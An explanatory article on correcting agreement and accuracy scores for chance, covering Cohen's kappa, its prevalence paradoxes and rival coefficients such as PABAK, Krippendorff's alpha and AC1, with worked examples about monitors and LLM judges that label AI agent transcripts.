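# Correcting interpretability and oversight metrics for chance and base rates

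## What does it mean to correct a score for chance?

Correcting a score for chance means rescaling it so that zero is the result expected from a source with no relevant information and one is the best possible result. Statisticians developed the standard forms in the 1950s and 1960s to help social scientists measure how far two people's agreement, when sorting the same material into categories, exceeds what unrelated sorting would produce. AI researchers now use the same arithmetic to test systems that monitor, grade or explain other AI systems.

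A monitor is a model or classifier that reads another model's outputs or written reasoning and flags bad behaviour. If 95% of the transcripts are harmless, a monitor that gives the right verdict on 95% of them is no more accurate than one that never flags anything. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or labels text in place of a human rater. Its agreement with people also has to be compared with chance, since two raters who answer only yes or no will often agree even if neither reads the text. A faithfulness score measures how accurately an explanation reflects what a model computed. Suppose researchers claim that a small set of a network's components performs some task, and the network still does 80% as well when they switch off everything else. To judge whether 80% is high, they need the result for a random set of components of the same size.

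### The general formula

Most corrections for chance have the same form:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (maximum − chance)

The numerator is the distance between the observed score and the level expected by chance. The denominator is the largest distance that was available.

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, someone who picks at random gets 25% right on average. A model that answers 40% correctly is 15 points above that level, out of a possible 75, so its corrected score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. Hugging Face's documentation page *Scores Normalization* describes this calculation for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The correction puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale: 70% on a task with two possible answers and 60% on a task with three both come out at 40 points out of 100. The leaderboard also set every score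 below the chance level to zero, which puts the average random guesser slightly above zero because below-chance scores no longer offset above-chance ones.

The formula for correcting a score for chance requires choosing a null model, which describes how scores would arise if there were no real association, and a maximum score (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026, *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*).

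Even on a multiple-choice test, the chance level can be set wrong. The leaderboard set it at one in ten for MMLU-Pro, on the assumption that every question had ten options. A user, ekurtic, counted the options and reported in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that only 83% of the questions had ten, while the rest had between three and nine. Depending on how many options those remaining questions have, a random guesser would get between 10.2% and 14% right. The leaderboard's staff agreed that the complaint was correct.

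### Cohen's kappa

With two raters there is often no answer key, so the chance level has to come from somewhere else. For example, two people might read the same 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work and either flag each one for bad behaviour or clear it.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Rater A clears | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

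Observed agreement is the share of items that both raters label the same way, here (450 + 450) / 1,000 = 0.90. The marginals are the totals at the edges of the table, which count how often each rater uses each label, regardless of the other rater's label.

In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calculating chance agreement from the raters' marginals, meaning how often each rater uses each label. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) quotes him as writing that chance agreement "is really determined by finding the joint probabilities of the marginals". Suppose raters A and B each flag half of the transcripts. If their labels were independent, both would flag 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the transcripts and both would clear another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. With an observed agreement of 0.90, Cohen's coefficient, kappa, is (0.90 − 0.50)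 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is observed agreement and p_e is chance agreement. To get p_e, we multiply the two raters' shares for each label and add up the products. Shuffling gives the same quantity. If rater A's labels stay in place and rater B's 500 flags and 500 clearances are assigned to the transcripts in random order, the two raters match on an average of 500 out of 1,000 transcripts. The shuffle preserves how often each rater flags but removes any connection between rater B's labels and the transcripts.

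An artificial example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (Bland, 2015) shows the effect of this correction. Observer A says yes to 20 subjects out of 100. Observers B and C each agree with A on 80 of the 100, but C says no to everyone. Chance agreement between A and B is 0.68, so their kappa is 0.37. Chance agreement between A and C is 0.80, the same as their observed agreement, so their kappa is zero. Kappa is negative when two sets of labels match less often than unrelated labels would, as happened in a few cases in the re-analysis of the Ames study of forensic firearms examiners.

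Kappa is now commonly used to evaluate LLM judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On single criteria, such as whether the chatbot validates a delusion, it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. By a widely used set of verbal bands from 1977, overall agreement was "substantial" for Gemini and Qwen and "moderate" for Kimi. But Bland points out that how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for.

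A larger study illustrates how easily the calculation can mislead. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. One of them, RewardBench, consists of pairs of answers of which one is known to be better, and its standard loading script always puts the better answer first. The correct label is then "A" every time. Chance agreement equals the share of items on which the judge says "A", which is also the observed agreement, and kappa came out at zero for every judge regardless of skill. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the same benchmark gave kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. (Whether kappa treats raters fairly when a category is merely rare is a much older dispute.)

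MT-Bench is a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts preferred one of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. The judges matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of items, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, as one would expect with three equally common labels. But one third is too low to explain the gap, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.775. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%.

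A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Raw agreement in the study leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them, so a judge's failures on ties lower only kappa. The figures fit the formula on RewardBench, which has no ties. The judges there agree with the key 91% of the time on average, so with chance at one half the formula predicts a drop of about nine points, and the study reports a drop of about ten. The recommendation to report kappa beside raw agreement is still sound, but the drop of 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench probably doesn't measure how much of the agreement was luck.

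### When one set of labels is the truth

Kappa treats both raters alike. Tests of monitors usually do not, because the researchers have labels that they take to be correct. Suppose that rater B's column in the table above is the truth and rater A is a monitor. Four further quantities then follow:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the true share of items that belong to the category of interest: 500 bad transcripts out of 1,000, or 0.50.
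- Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the monitor flags: 450 of the 500 bad transcripts, or 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of true negatives that it leaves unflagged: 450 of the 500 harmless transcripts, or 0.90.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive: 450 of 500 flags, or 0.90.

The last three are equal only because the table is symmetrical, and their chance levels differ. A monitor that flags 30% of transcripts at random has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70. Its precision is 0.50, the prevalence, because a random selection has the same proportion of bad transcripts as the whole collection. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1.00 without using any information, but its specificity is zero. We therefore can't tell from any one of these numbers whether a monitor is detecting anything.

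### Two meanings of chance

So far, "chance" has meant the average result of an uninformed rater. Statisticians also use the word for sampling noise, the random variation in results on a finite set of items. A corrected score measures how far a result lies above the uninformed rater's average, while a significance test measures how often such a rater would score at least that high.

How far a score is above the chance level and how easily luck could produce it are separate questions. Bland describes ten analysts who classed 40 statements from family conversations as made in the role of adult, parent or child. A version of kappa for many raters came to 0.43, with a standard error of 0.022. That is 19.6 standard errors above zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation, yet the analysts' agreement was less than halfway from chance to full agreement. A model that gets four out of five yes-or-no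 questions right has a higher corrected score, 0.60, but flipping a coin would do at least as well about 19% of the time. Asking more questions would reduce the noise but leave the coin's average at one half.

The two meanings overlap when researchers try many versions of something and report the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, studied this for prompts, the instructions and examples given to a language model before a question. They argue that if a team tries ten prompts and keeps the best, the fair comparison is with the best of ten random guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right. The probability that all of t independent guessers get at most k right is F(k) raised to the power t, which determines the expected score of the best one. On 100 two-way questions, the best of ten guessers averages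 57.5%. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best one to average that score.

The adjustment changed many conclusions. Yauney and Mimno tested six fairly small language models on 16 tasks, choosing from up to 200 sets of worked examples in each experiment. The best score beat ordinary random guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the expected best score of as many random guessers as there were sets. Because of sampling noise, picking the best of many scores raises the score expected from guessing alone, so the chance term in the formula has to rise too.

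### What the comparison keeps

Yauney and Mimno gave their guesser the same number of questions, options and attempts as the real model, but no knowledge of the answers. Their guesser is a null baseline, which is a system that lacks the property in question but otherwise resembles the real one as closely as possible. Researchers have to judge how close the resemblance should be, and their choice changes the score.

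A small table from Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, makes this concrete. Two people label 100 utterances as either statements or requests for information, and they agree on 70. The first uses "statement" 30 times and the second 40 times. If the comparison keeps only the number of labels, each uninformed rater picks either label half the time, chance agreement is 0.50, and the corrected score is 0.40. If it keeps each rater's own marginals, as kappa does, chance agreement is 0.54 and the score is 0.35. (Other coefficients make other choices here.)

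The maximum is also a choice. Because the two people use the labels at different rates, they could have agreed on at most 90 utterances without changing those rates. Lippitt and colleagues explain that Cohen considered a variant that equals one when agreement is as high as those rates allow. For this table, it gives (0.70 − 0.54) / (0.90 − 0.54) = 0.44. The same labels have now produced corrected scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.44.

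In interpretability research, which studies the internals of neural networks, the choice of chance baseline can reverse a finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment that trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal activations of BERT, a language model. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer could a statistical test distinguish them from probes on copies of BERT with random weights. As the paper notes, different baselines test different things. Random guessing keeps only the number of labels, while the randomised copies also keep the network's architecture and input text.

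Correcting a score for chance, whether for kappa, a monitor or any measure of explanation, requires deciding what the uninformed comparison should hold fixed. If it holds too little fixed, a method gets credit for things the score isn't meant to measure, such as information already present in the input text. Holding too much fixed can deny credit that is deserved. Kappa, for example, takes each rater's flagging rate as given, so if two careful raters have both worked out that bad behaviour is common, the agreement that follows from this shared knowledge counts as chance. Building a null model from the observed data can also cause technical problems, and Lippitt and colleagues give a case in which the corrected score can never rise above zero.

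## Why does Cohen's kappa fall when one category is rare, and is that a fault?

Cohen's kappa falls when one category is rare because chance agreement rises. Two raters who clear nearly every transcript will agree on most of them even if their labels are unrelated. In the example below, raters A and B read another 1,000 transcripts, and each flags 60.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B clears | Total |
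|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Rater A clears | 50 | 890 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is (10 + 890) / 1,000 = 0.90, the same as in the earlier example where each rater flagged half the transcripts and kappa was 0.80. But chance agreement is now 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11. Statisticians and medical researchers have argued for decades about whether this drop is a defect.

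### The two paradoxes

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two odd results of this kind in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. As Shankar and Bangdiwala explain in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014), the first, described above, is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when both raters use one label far more than the other. The second is that, at the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters' marginals differ than when they match.

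Three examples from *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* illustrate the second paradox. Here each pair of raters labels 100 transcripts and agrees on 80.

| Flags by A and B | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both clear | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 60 and 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 60 and 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

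The top two rows have the same number of joint flags and the same number of joint clearances, but kappa is higher when the disagreements fall on one side than when they are split evenly. Moving them to one side lowers chance agreement, and at a fixed observed agreement, kappa rises as chance agreement falls. With two labels, chance agreement is above one half when both raters favour the same label, exactly one half when either rater uses the labels equally, and below one half when the raters favour opposite labels. According to the paper, raters seldom favour opposite labels in practice, because researchers usually employ experts or train their raters first.

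Byrt, Bishop and Carlin published a formula in 1993 that contains both effects. Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, gives it in this form:

kappa = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The prevalence index (PI) is the share of items that both raters flag minus the share that both clear. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two raters' flagging rates. In the table of 1,000 transcripts, PI is −0.88 and BI is zero, so kappa is 0.0256 / 0.2256 = 0.11. If rater A alone had flagged all 100 of the disputed transcripts, BI would be 0.10 and kappa would rise only to 0.15. Differences in flagging rate are often small, and squaring makes them smaller, so the second paradox usually matters less than the first.

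This isn't clearly a fault either. When A flags 60 transcripts and B flags 80, they can agree on at most 80, and in the example they reach that maximum because B, though less strict, flags everything that A flags. Kappa is calculated with the difference in strictness taken as given, so it comes out higher. That suits a researcher who wants to know whether two raters respond to the same features of a transcript, but not a team that plans to use the raters interchangeably, for whom a difference in strictness is an error like any other. Xie reports that Krippendorff objected to kappa for this reason in 2004.

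### How prevalence enters the formula

We can't tell from the table of 1,000 transcripts whether kappa is low because bad behaviour is rare or because the raters are poor. To separate the two, we need a model in which the raters' skill stays fixed while prevalence changes. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) provides such a model.

Let p be the prevalence of bad transcripts. Suppose that both raters have the same sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and that their errors are independent given whether a transcript is bad.

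1. Each rater flags a share q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) of the transcripts. The first term is correct flags and the second is false alarms.
2. Both raters flag a share p × Se² + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)².
3. Unrelated raters with the same flagging rate would both flag a share q². Subtracting this from the share in step 2 leaves p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)².
4. Joint clearances exceed their chance level by the same amount, so observed minus chance agreement is twice that quantity. One minus chance agreement is 2q(1 − q). The twos cancel.

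The result is:

kappa = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (q(1 − q))

For two raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, who read 1,000 transcripts, the formula gives these averages:

| Prevalence | Flags per rater | Both flag | Both would flag by chance | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 410 | 250 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 32 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
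| 1% | 108 | 18 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The raters' skill and rate of agreement are the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, however, each rater catches nine bad transcripts and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones. Because their errors are independent, the false alarms mostly fall on different transcripts, so the two lists of flags overlap little.

Most of the fall happens when prevalence is close to 0% or 100%. At a prevalence of 30% or 70%, kappa for these raters is still 0.60. Kappa peaks at a prevalence of 50% only because the raters' sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, kappa reaches its maximum of 0.48 when about 32% of transcripts are bad.

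Sensitivity hardly affects kappa when a category is very rare. At 1% prevalence, raising the raters' sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 moves kappa from 0.07 to 0.08, while raising their specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 instead moves it to 0.42. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) warns about this. If missed cases matter as much as false alarms, kappa on its own is a poor summary of how good the raters are.

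The model assumes that each transcript is either bad or harmless. Often raters instead apply a cut-off to something continuous, as doctors do when they diagnose high blood pressure. Kraemer shows that kappa still depends on where the cut-off is. If the underlying measurement has a reliability of 0.70, which researchers usually accept, kappa is at most 0.494. It reaches that value when the cut-off splits the population in half, and falls as the cut-off moves towards either end.

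### Is the drop a distortion?

Critics of kappa often point to data in which raters agree on nearly everything and kappa is close to zero. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomly assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. Observed agreement on this question was 0.842, but kappa was 0.042. Zec and colleagues concluded that kappa was misleading and recommended a different coefficient, AC1.

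Their counts support the low kappa better than they support that conclusion. One evaluator used the label "community" four times, another used it six times, and the third never used it. An agreement of 0.842 corresponds to 48 unanimous trials out of 57, and all 48 must be "individual" because the third evaluator never chose the other label. The other nine trials received ten "community" labels, so two evaluators chose it for the same trial only once. These ratings would therefore be of little help in finding the community trials. But the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, so the study had too few such trials to show that the evaluators were bad at recognising them.

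*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who rated the same 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes, 52 of them "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. The paper then alters the data so that the 53 agreements are 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and kappa rises to 0.77. Agreement is 88% in both versions. But in the original data only eight eyes received a "no" from either examiner, and the examiners agreed on one of the eight. In the altered data they agree on 26 out of 33. Only the altered data show that the examiners can recognise a "no".

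De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues make a more careful objection in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (2013). They distinguish agreement, which is absolute, from reliability, which compares the size of the errors with the differences between the people measured. A scale that is wrong by half a kilogram is reliable for adults, who range from about 50 kg to over 100 kg, but unreliable for newborn babies, who range from about 1.5 kg to 5 kg. De Vet and colleagues argue that kappa measures reliability, whereas a doctor with one patient wants to know how likely a colleague is to give the same diagnosis.

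They illustrate the point with two invented tables, modelled on a real study, in which rheumatologists judge whether joint damage has progressed in 46 patients. Agreement is 0.826 in both tables. Kappa is 0.45 where the doctors see progression in 80% of patients and 0.63 where they see it in 37%. In place of kappa, de Vet and colleagues recommend specific agreement, which is calculated separately for each label. For flags, the formula is:

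specific agreement = 2 × both flag / (2 × both flag + disagreements)

In the table where progression is common, specific agreement is 89% for "progression" and 56% for "no progression". A doctor can act on those two numbers more easily than on a kappa of 0.45.

For our 1,000 transcripts, specific agreement is 95% for clearances but only 17% for flags. So the critics' preferred measure also shows that these raters seldom flag the same transcripts. Raw agreement is still 0.90 because 890 of the 900 matches are clearances.

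### What kappa measures in a population

Kraemer defends kappa as a measure of how well ratings pick up real differences between the members of a population. Ratings can fail at this because the raters are careless or because the members hardly differ. When two raters flag at the same rate, kappa equals the probability that the second rater flags a transcript the first flagged, minus the probability that the second flags one the first cleared. In the table of 1,000 transcripts, these probabilities are 10/60 = 0.167 and 50/940 = 0.053, so kappa is 0.11.

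Kappa also indicates how much data a study needs. Suppose a team is testing whether bad behaviour is associated with another yes-or-no property of a transcript, such as whether the agent had internet access. Errors in the labels weaken the association, so the team needs more transcripts. Kraemer shows that the required number is roughly the number needed with perfect labels, divided by the product of the two kappas. If the other property is recorded without error, our raters with 0.9 sensitivity and specificity need about 1.6 times as many transcripts at 50% prevalence, 2.6 times as many at 10% and 15 times as many at 1%. The fall in kappa therefore reflects a real increase in the data needed, which observed agreement does not show because it is 0.82 in all three cases.

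*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives a more recent defence, which starts from the lowest possible agreement. If two raters each use one label 90% of the time, they can disagree on at most 20% of items, so they must agree on at least 80%. In our table each rater flags 6% of items, so agreement can't be lower than 88%, and the observed 90% is near the bottom of the possible range.

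Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. According to Xie, he regarded dependence on how often the raters use each label as the purpose of the correction, and considered dependence on the true prevalence negligible. The effect of true prevalence is small for moderately common categories, as kappa changes little between 50% and 30%. It is large for rare ones, where kappa for the same raters drops from 0.64 to 0.07.

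The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. Kappa's defenders show that it drops for a real reason, since the same error rates make ratings less useful for telling cases apart when cases are rare. But a low kappa is not evidence of poor raters, as the critics show and Kraemer herself says. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 at 5% prevalence, kappa is 0.448, which she thinks may be close to the best that any diagnostic procedure could achieve in such a population. It is therefore a mistake to read kappa as a grade for the raters, though it works as intended as a description of how well they separate cases in a particular collection. De Vet and colleagues accept that reliability is the right thing to measure in screening, where the aim is to find abnormal cases in a large population. Searching many transcripts for rare bad behaviour is a task of that kind.

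Kappa is most awkward when at least one rater uses only one label. If only one rater clears every transcript, kappa is zero, as in Bland's example. If both do, observed and chance agreement are both 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Xie quotes a reply by Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda that a kappa of zero means either that the raters can't detect the differences or that there are none to detect, and that this is "not a flaw". Xie finds the reply unconvincing, because two qualified raters who agree on 80% or 90% of cases surely deserve some credit. They may deserve it, but the data don't show that they do, because a collection without bad transcripts can only show whether raters raise false alarms, not whether they would recognise bad behaviour.

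### Comparing kappas from different populations

Kappa depends on both the raters and the population, so a difference between two kappas may come from either. Two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 get a kappa of 0.36 when half the items are bad. Two raters with 0.95 on both get a kappa of 0.14 when 1% of the items are bad, so ranking the pairs by kappa would put the less accurate pair first.

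Erdmann and colleagues illustrate this with a study in *The Lancet* in which four doctors examined each of 24 patients, most of whom had respiratory disorders, for a particular chest sign. Kappa was 0.50. The study did not measure the doctors' error rates, but a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.93 would produce that kappa if 10% of patients had the sign. If only 1% of the population of interest has the sign, the same doctors would get a kappa of 0.10 there. The choice of patients alone could therefore change kappa by a factor of five.

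Erdmann and colleagues want a random sample from the population in which the raters will work, and they reject some methodologists' advice to use equal numbers in each category. They are right about kappa, because its value depends on the proportion of each category in the sample. Our raters with a kappa of 0.64 on a test set that is half bad transcripts would have 0.07 on real traffic with 1% bad transcripts. However, a representative sample may contain very few cases of the rare category, which makes the estimate unstable. In the table of 1,000 transcripts, if the raters had agreed on 20 flagged transcripts instead of 10, with each still flagging 60, kappa would have been 0.29 instead of 0.11.

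Converting a kappa from one prevalence to another with the formula above requires the raters' sensitivity and specificity, which kappa alone doesn't supply. Those rates must also stay the same in the new population, and they may not, because a collection of blatant misconduct is easier to label than one of borderline cases. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, and *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* cautions against taking this for granted. Suppose that at 1% prevalence our two raters wrongly flag the same 99 harmless transcripts instead of different ones. Kappa then rises from 0.07 to 0.99, even though more than nine in ten of their flags are false.

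Kappas are safer to compare when they come from the same items, because prevalence is then the same for every rater, so the overall kappas of the three LLM judges in the psychosis study can be compared. Differences between single criteria are harder to interpret, because some criteria may apply to far fewer replies than others, and that alone could lower their kappas.

### Verbal scales

Researchers often translate kappa into words. The best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, calls values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Altman's textbook of 1991 and a textbook by Fleiss and colleagues from 2003 use other words and, in the second case, other boundaries. Applied to the two raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the scales give these verdicts:

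| Prevalence | Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | substantial | good | fair to good |
| 10% | 0.39 | fair | fair | poor |
| 1% | 0.07 | slight | poor | poor |

The scales disagree, and on each of them the same raters get a different grade at different prevalences. Xie quotes Ludbrook's view that Landis and Koch's approach "has no sound theoretical basis". Even specialists apply the labels loosely. Kraemer wrote that a kappa of 0.448 would count as "poor" by Landis and Koch's standards, though it falls in their "moderate" band.

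A fixed band is also much stricter for a rare category than for a common one. At 50% prevalence, raters who catch 90% of bad transcripts can wrongly flag about one harmless transcript in ten and still reach "substantial" agreement. At 1% prevalence, they can wrongly flag only about four in a thousand. Whether a team needs raters that accurate depends on how it will use the flags, which the label "substantial" doesn't reflect.

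## Do the alternative agreement coefficients do better?

Most coefficients that statisticians have proposed in place of kappa keep its formula, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), and change only the chance term. In the table of 1,000 transcripts where each rater flags 60 and the two agree on 900, chance agreement ranges from 0.11 to 0.89 depending on the coefficient, so the corrected score falls from 0.89 to 0.11 as chance agreement rises. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), two coefficients dominate, Krippendorff's alpha in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields, and complaints about both have grown since 2013.

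### Labels treated as equally likely

The simplest rival is S, which Bennett and colleagues published in 1954. Its chance model is a rater who picks every label equally often, so with q labels chance agreement is 1/q. With two labels the formula becomes:

S = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2p_o − 1

For our table this gives 0.80. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin derived the same quantity from kappa in 1993. They set both the prevalence index and the bias index in their formula to zero, which leaves 2p_o − 1, and called the result prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. Delgado and Tibau (2019) point out in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* that Byrt and colleagues wanted researchers to report PABAK together with kappa.

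With two labels, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. Each can be calculated from the other, and both rank any set of judges in the same order.

S also depends on how many labels the form offers. If we add a third label, "unsure", to the transcript study and no rating changes, chance agreement drops to one third and S rises from 0.80 to 0.85.

### Pooled marginals

Scott's pi, from 1955, calculates chance agreement by averaging the two raters' shares for each label, squaring the averages and adding the squares. If π is the average share of flags, chance agreement is π² + (1 − π)². In our table both raters flag 6%, so pi has the same chance term as kappa, 0.8872, and the same value, 0.11.

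Kappa and pi differ only when the raters' marginals differ. In the earlier examples, with 100 transcripts and 80 agreements, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.55 when the raters went from flagging 70 each to flagging 60 and 80. Pi is 0.52 in both cases because it uses the raters' average, which stays at 70. Pi therefore avoids the objection that kappa can be higher for raters who differ in strictness.

In *Inter-Rater Reliability*, the statistician Kilem Gwet (2002) interprets the pooled share in pi as the probability that a randomly chosen rater flags a randomly chosen item, which makes sense even if the raters flag at different rates. He rejected the view that pi assumes both raters flag at the same rate, though it appears in some later papers, including *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Fleiss's kappa, the usual coefficient for three or more raters, reduces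 to pi when there are only two, as Gwet (2020) notes in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha's expected disagreement is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from both raters' pooled labels. Our pool has 120 flags and 1,880 clearances, so this probability is 0.1129. Observed disagreement is 0.10, which makes alpha 0.114, against 0.113 for pi. With two raters, alpha exceeds pi by (1 − pi) / 2n, where n is the number of items, so the gap rarely matters beyond a few dozen items. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, complain that alpha therefore falls as a sample grows, with everything else equal. But the adjustment is there because a label can't be paired with itself, which makes a difference in a small pool.

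Alpha's main attraction is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with labels that differ from each other by varying amounts. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), Hayes and Krippendorff proposed it as the standard measure for content analysis. But when there are only two labels and one is rare, alpha has the same problem as kappa.

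### Raters who sometimes guess

AC1 comes from a different idea of what chance agreement is. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives it for two labels as follows:

1. On each item, a rater either knows the right label or guesses by flipping a fair coin.
2. A match is due to chance if at least one rater guessed. When that happens the two match half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one of them guessed.
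3. Nobody can observe that probability. Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), which is zero when the raters use only one label and one when they use both equally.
4. Chance agreement is therefore 2π(1 − π).

In our table, step 3 gives 0.2256, chance agreement is 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.89.

We can test the approximation on raters who behave exactly as step 1 describes. A rater who guesses on 20% of items gets half of those right, which gives the sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 used in earlier examples. At least one of two such raters guesses on 1 − 0.8² = 36% of items, so true chance agreement is half that, or 0.18. They agree on 82% of items, and the score AC1 is meant to estimate is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78 at every prevalence. In Gwet's 2002 table for these raters, AC1 is 0.78 at 1% prevalence, 0.74 at 10% and 0.64 at 50%. Kappa rises from 0.07 to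 0.64 over the same range.

The best argument for AC1 is that when the category is rare and the raters work as the model describes, AC1 is close to the right answer and kappa is far from it. At 50% prevalence, both are too low. Step 3 then treats an even split of labels as a sign that someone guessed on every item, but careful raters would also split their labels evenly if half the transcripts were bad.

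### Positive agreement, negative agreement and the Matthews correlation

As before, specific agreement in our table is 0.17 for flags (positive agreement) and 0.95 for clearances (negative agreement). If we treat one rater's labels as the truth, positive agreement is the F1 score used in machine learning.

Neither number corrects for chance. Two unrelated raters who each flag 6% of items would have a positive agreement of 0.06 and a negative agreement of 0.94. With these values, the general formula gives (0.167 − 0.06) / 0.94 = 0.11 for flags and (0.947 − 0.94) / 0.06 = 0.11 for clearances. Both equal kappa, and algebra shows that correcting either form of specific agreement for chance gives kappa in any two-by-two table where kappa exists.

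The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros. If both raters flag a items, only the first flags b, only the second flags c and both clear d, it is:

Matthews = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

For our table, the Matthews correlation is 6,400 / 56,400 = 0.11. Delgado and Tibau prove that it equals kappa whenever the table is symmetric, as ours is. The Matthews correlation therefore falls with prevalence just as kappa does.

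### A judge that always says "no"

Suppose human raters answer "yes" for 50 of 1,000 items. One LLM judge answers "no" every time without reading anything. A second judge correctly answers "yes" for 45 of the 50 and wrongly answers "yes" for 95 of the other 950. The table compares the two judges' scores with those of raters A and B.

| | Raters A and B | Judge that always says "no" | Judge that finds 45 of 50 |
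|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Pi and alpha | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | 0.17 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Negative agreement | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Matthews | 0.11 | undefined | 0.50 |

PABAK and AC1 both score the judge that reads nothing above the judge that finds nine in ten of the positives. They also give the second judge about the same score as raters A and B, who rarely flag the same transcript. This happens because an uninformed rater in PABAK's model uses both labels equally often, and a guessing rater in AC1's model flips a fair coin. A judge that has learned only that "no" is usually right does much better than either of these raters.

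Such a judge can be less crude than the one in the table. If it says "yes" to a random 5% of items, it matches the humans on 90.5% of all items on average. Kappa is then zero, PABAK 0.81 and AC1 0.90. Menzner and Leidner (2026) likewise warn in *Multi-Label Agreement* that PABAK and AC1 can both be positive when raters label independently but favour the same answer.

### How a defender of AC1 can answer

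A defender can argue that the score is correct because the judge and the humans give the same label to 95% of the items, and that whether the judge can find rare cases is a separate question.

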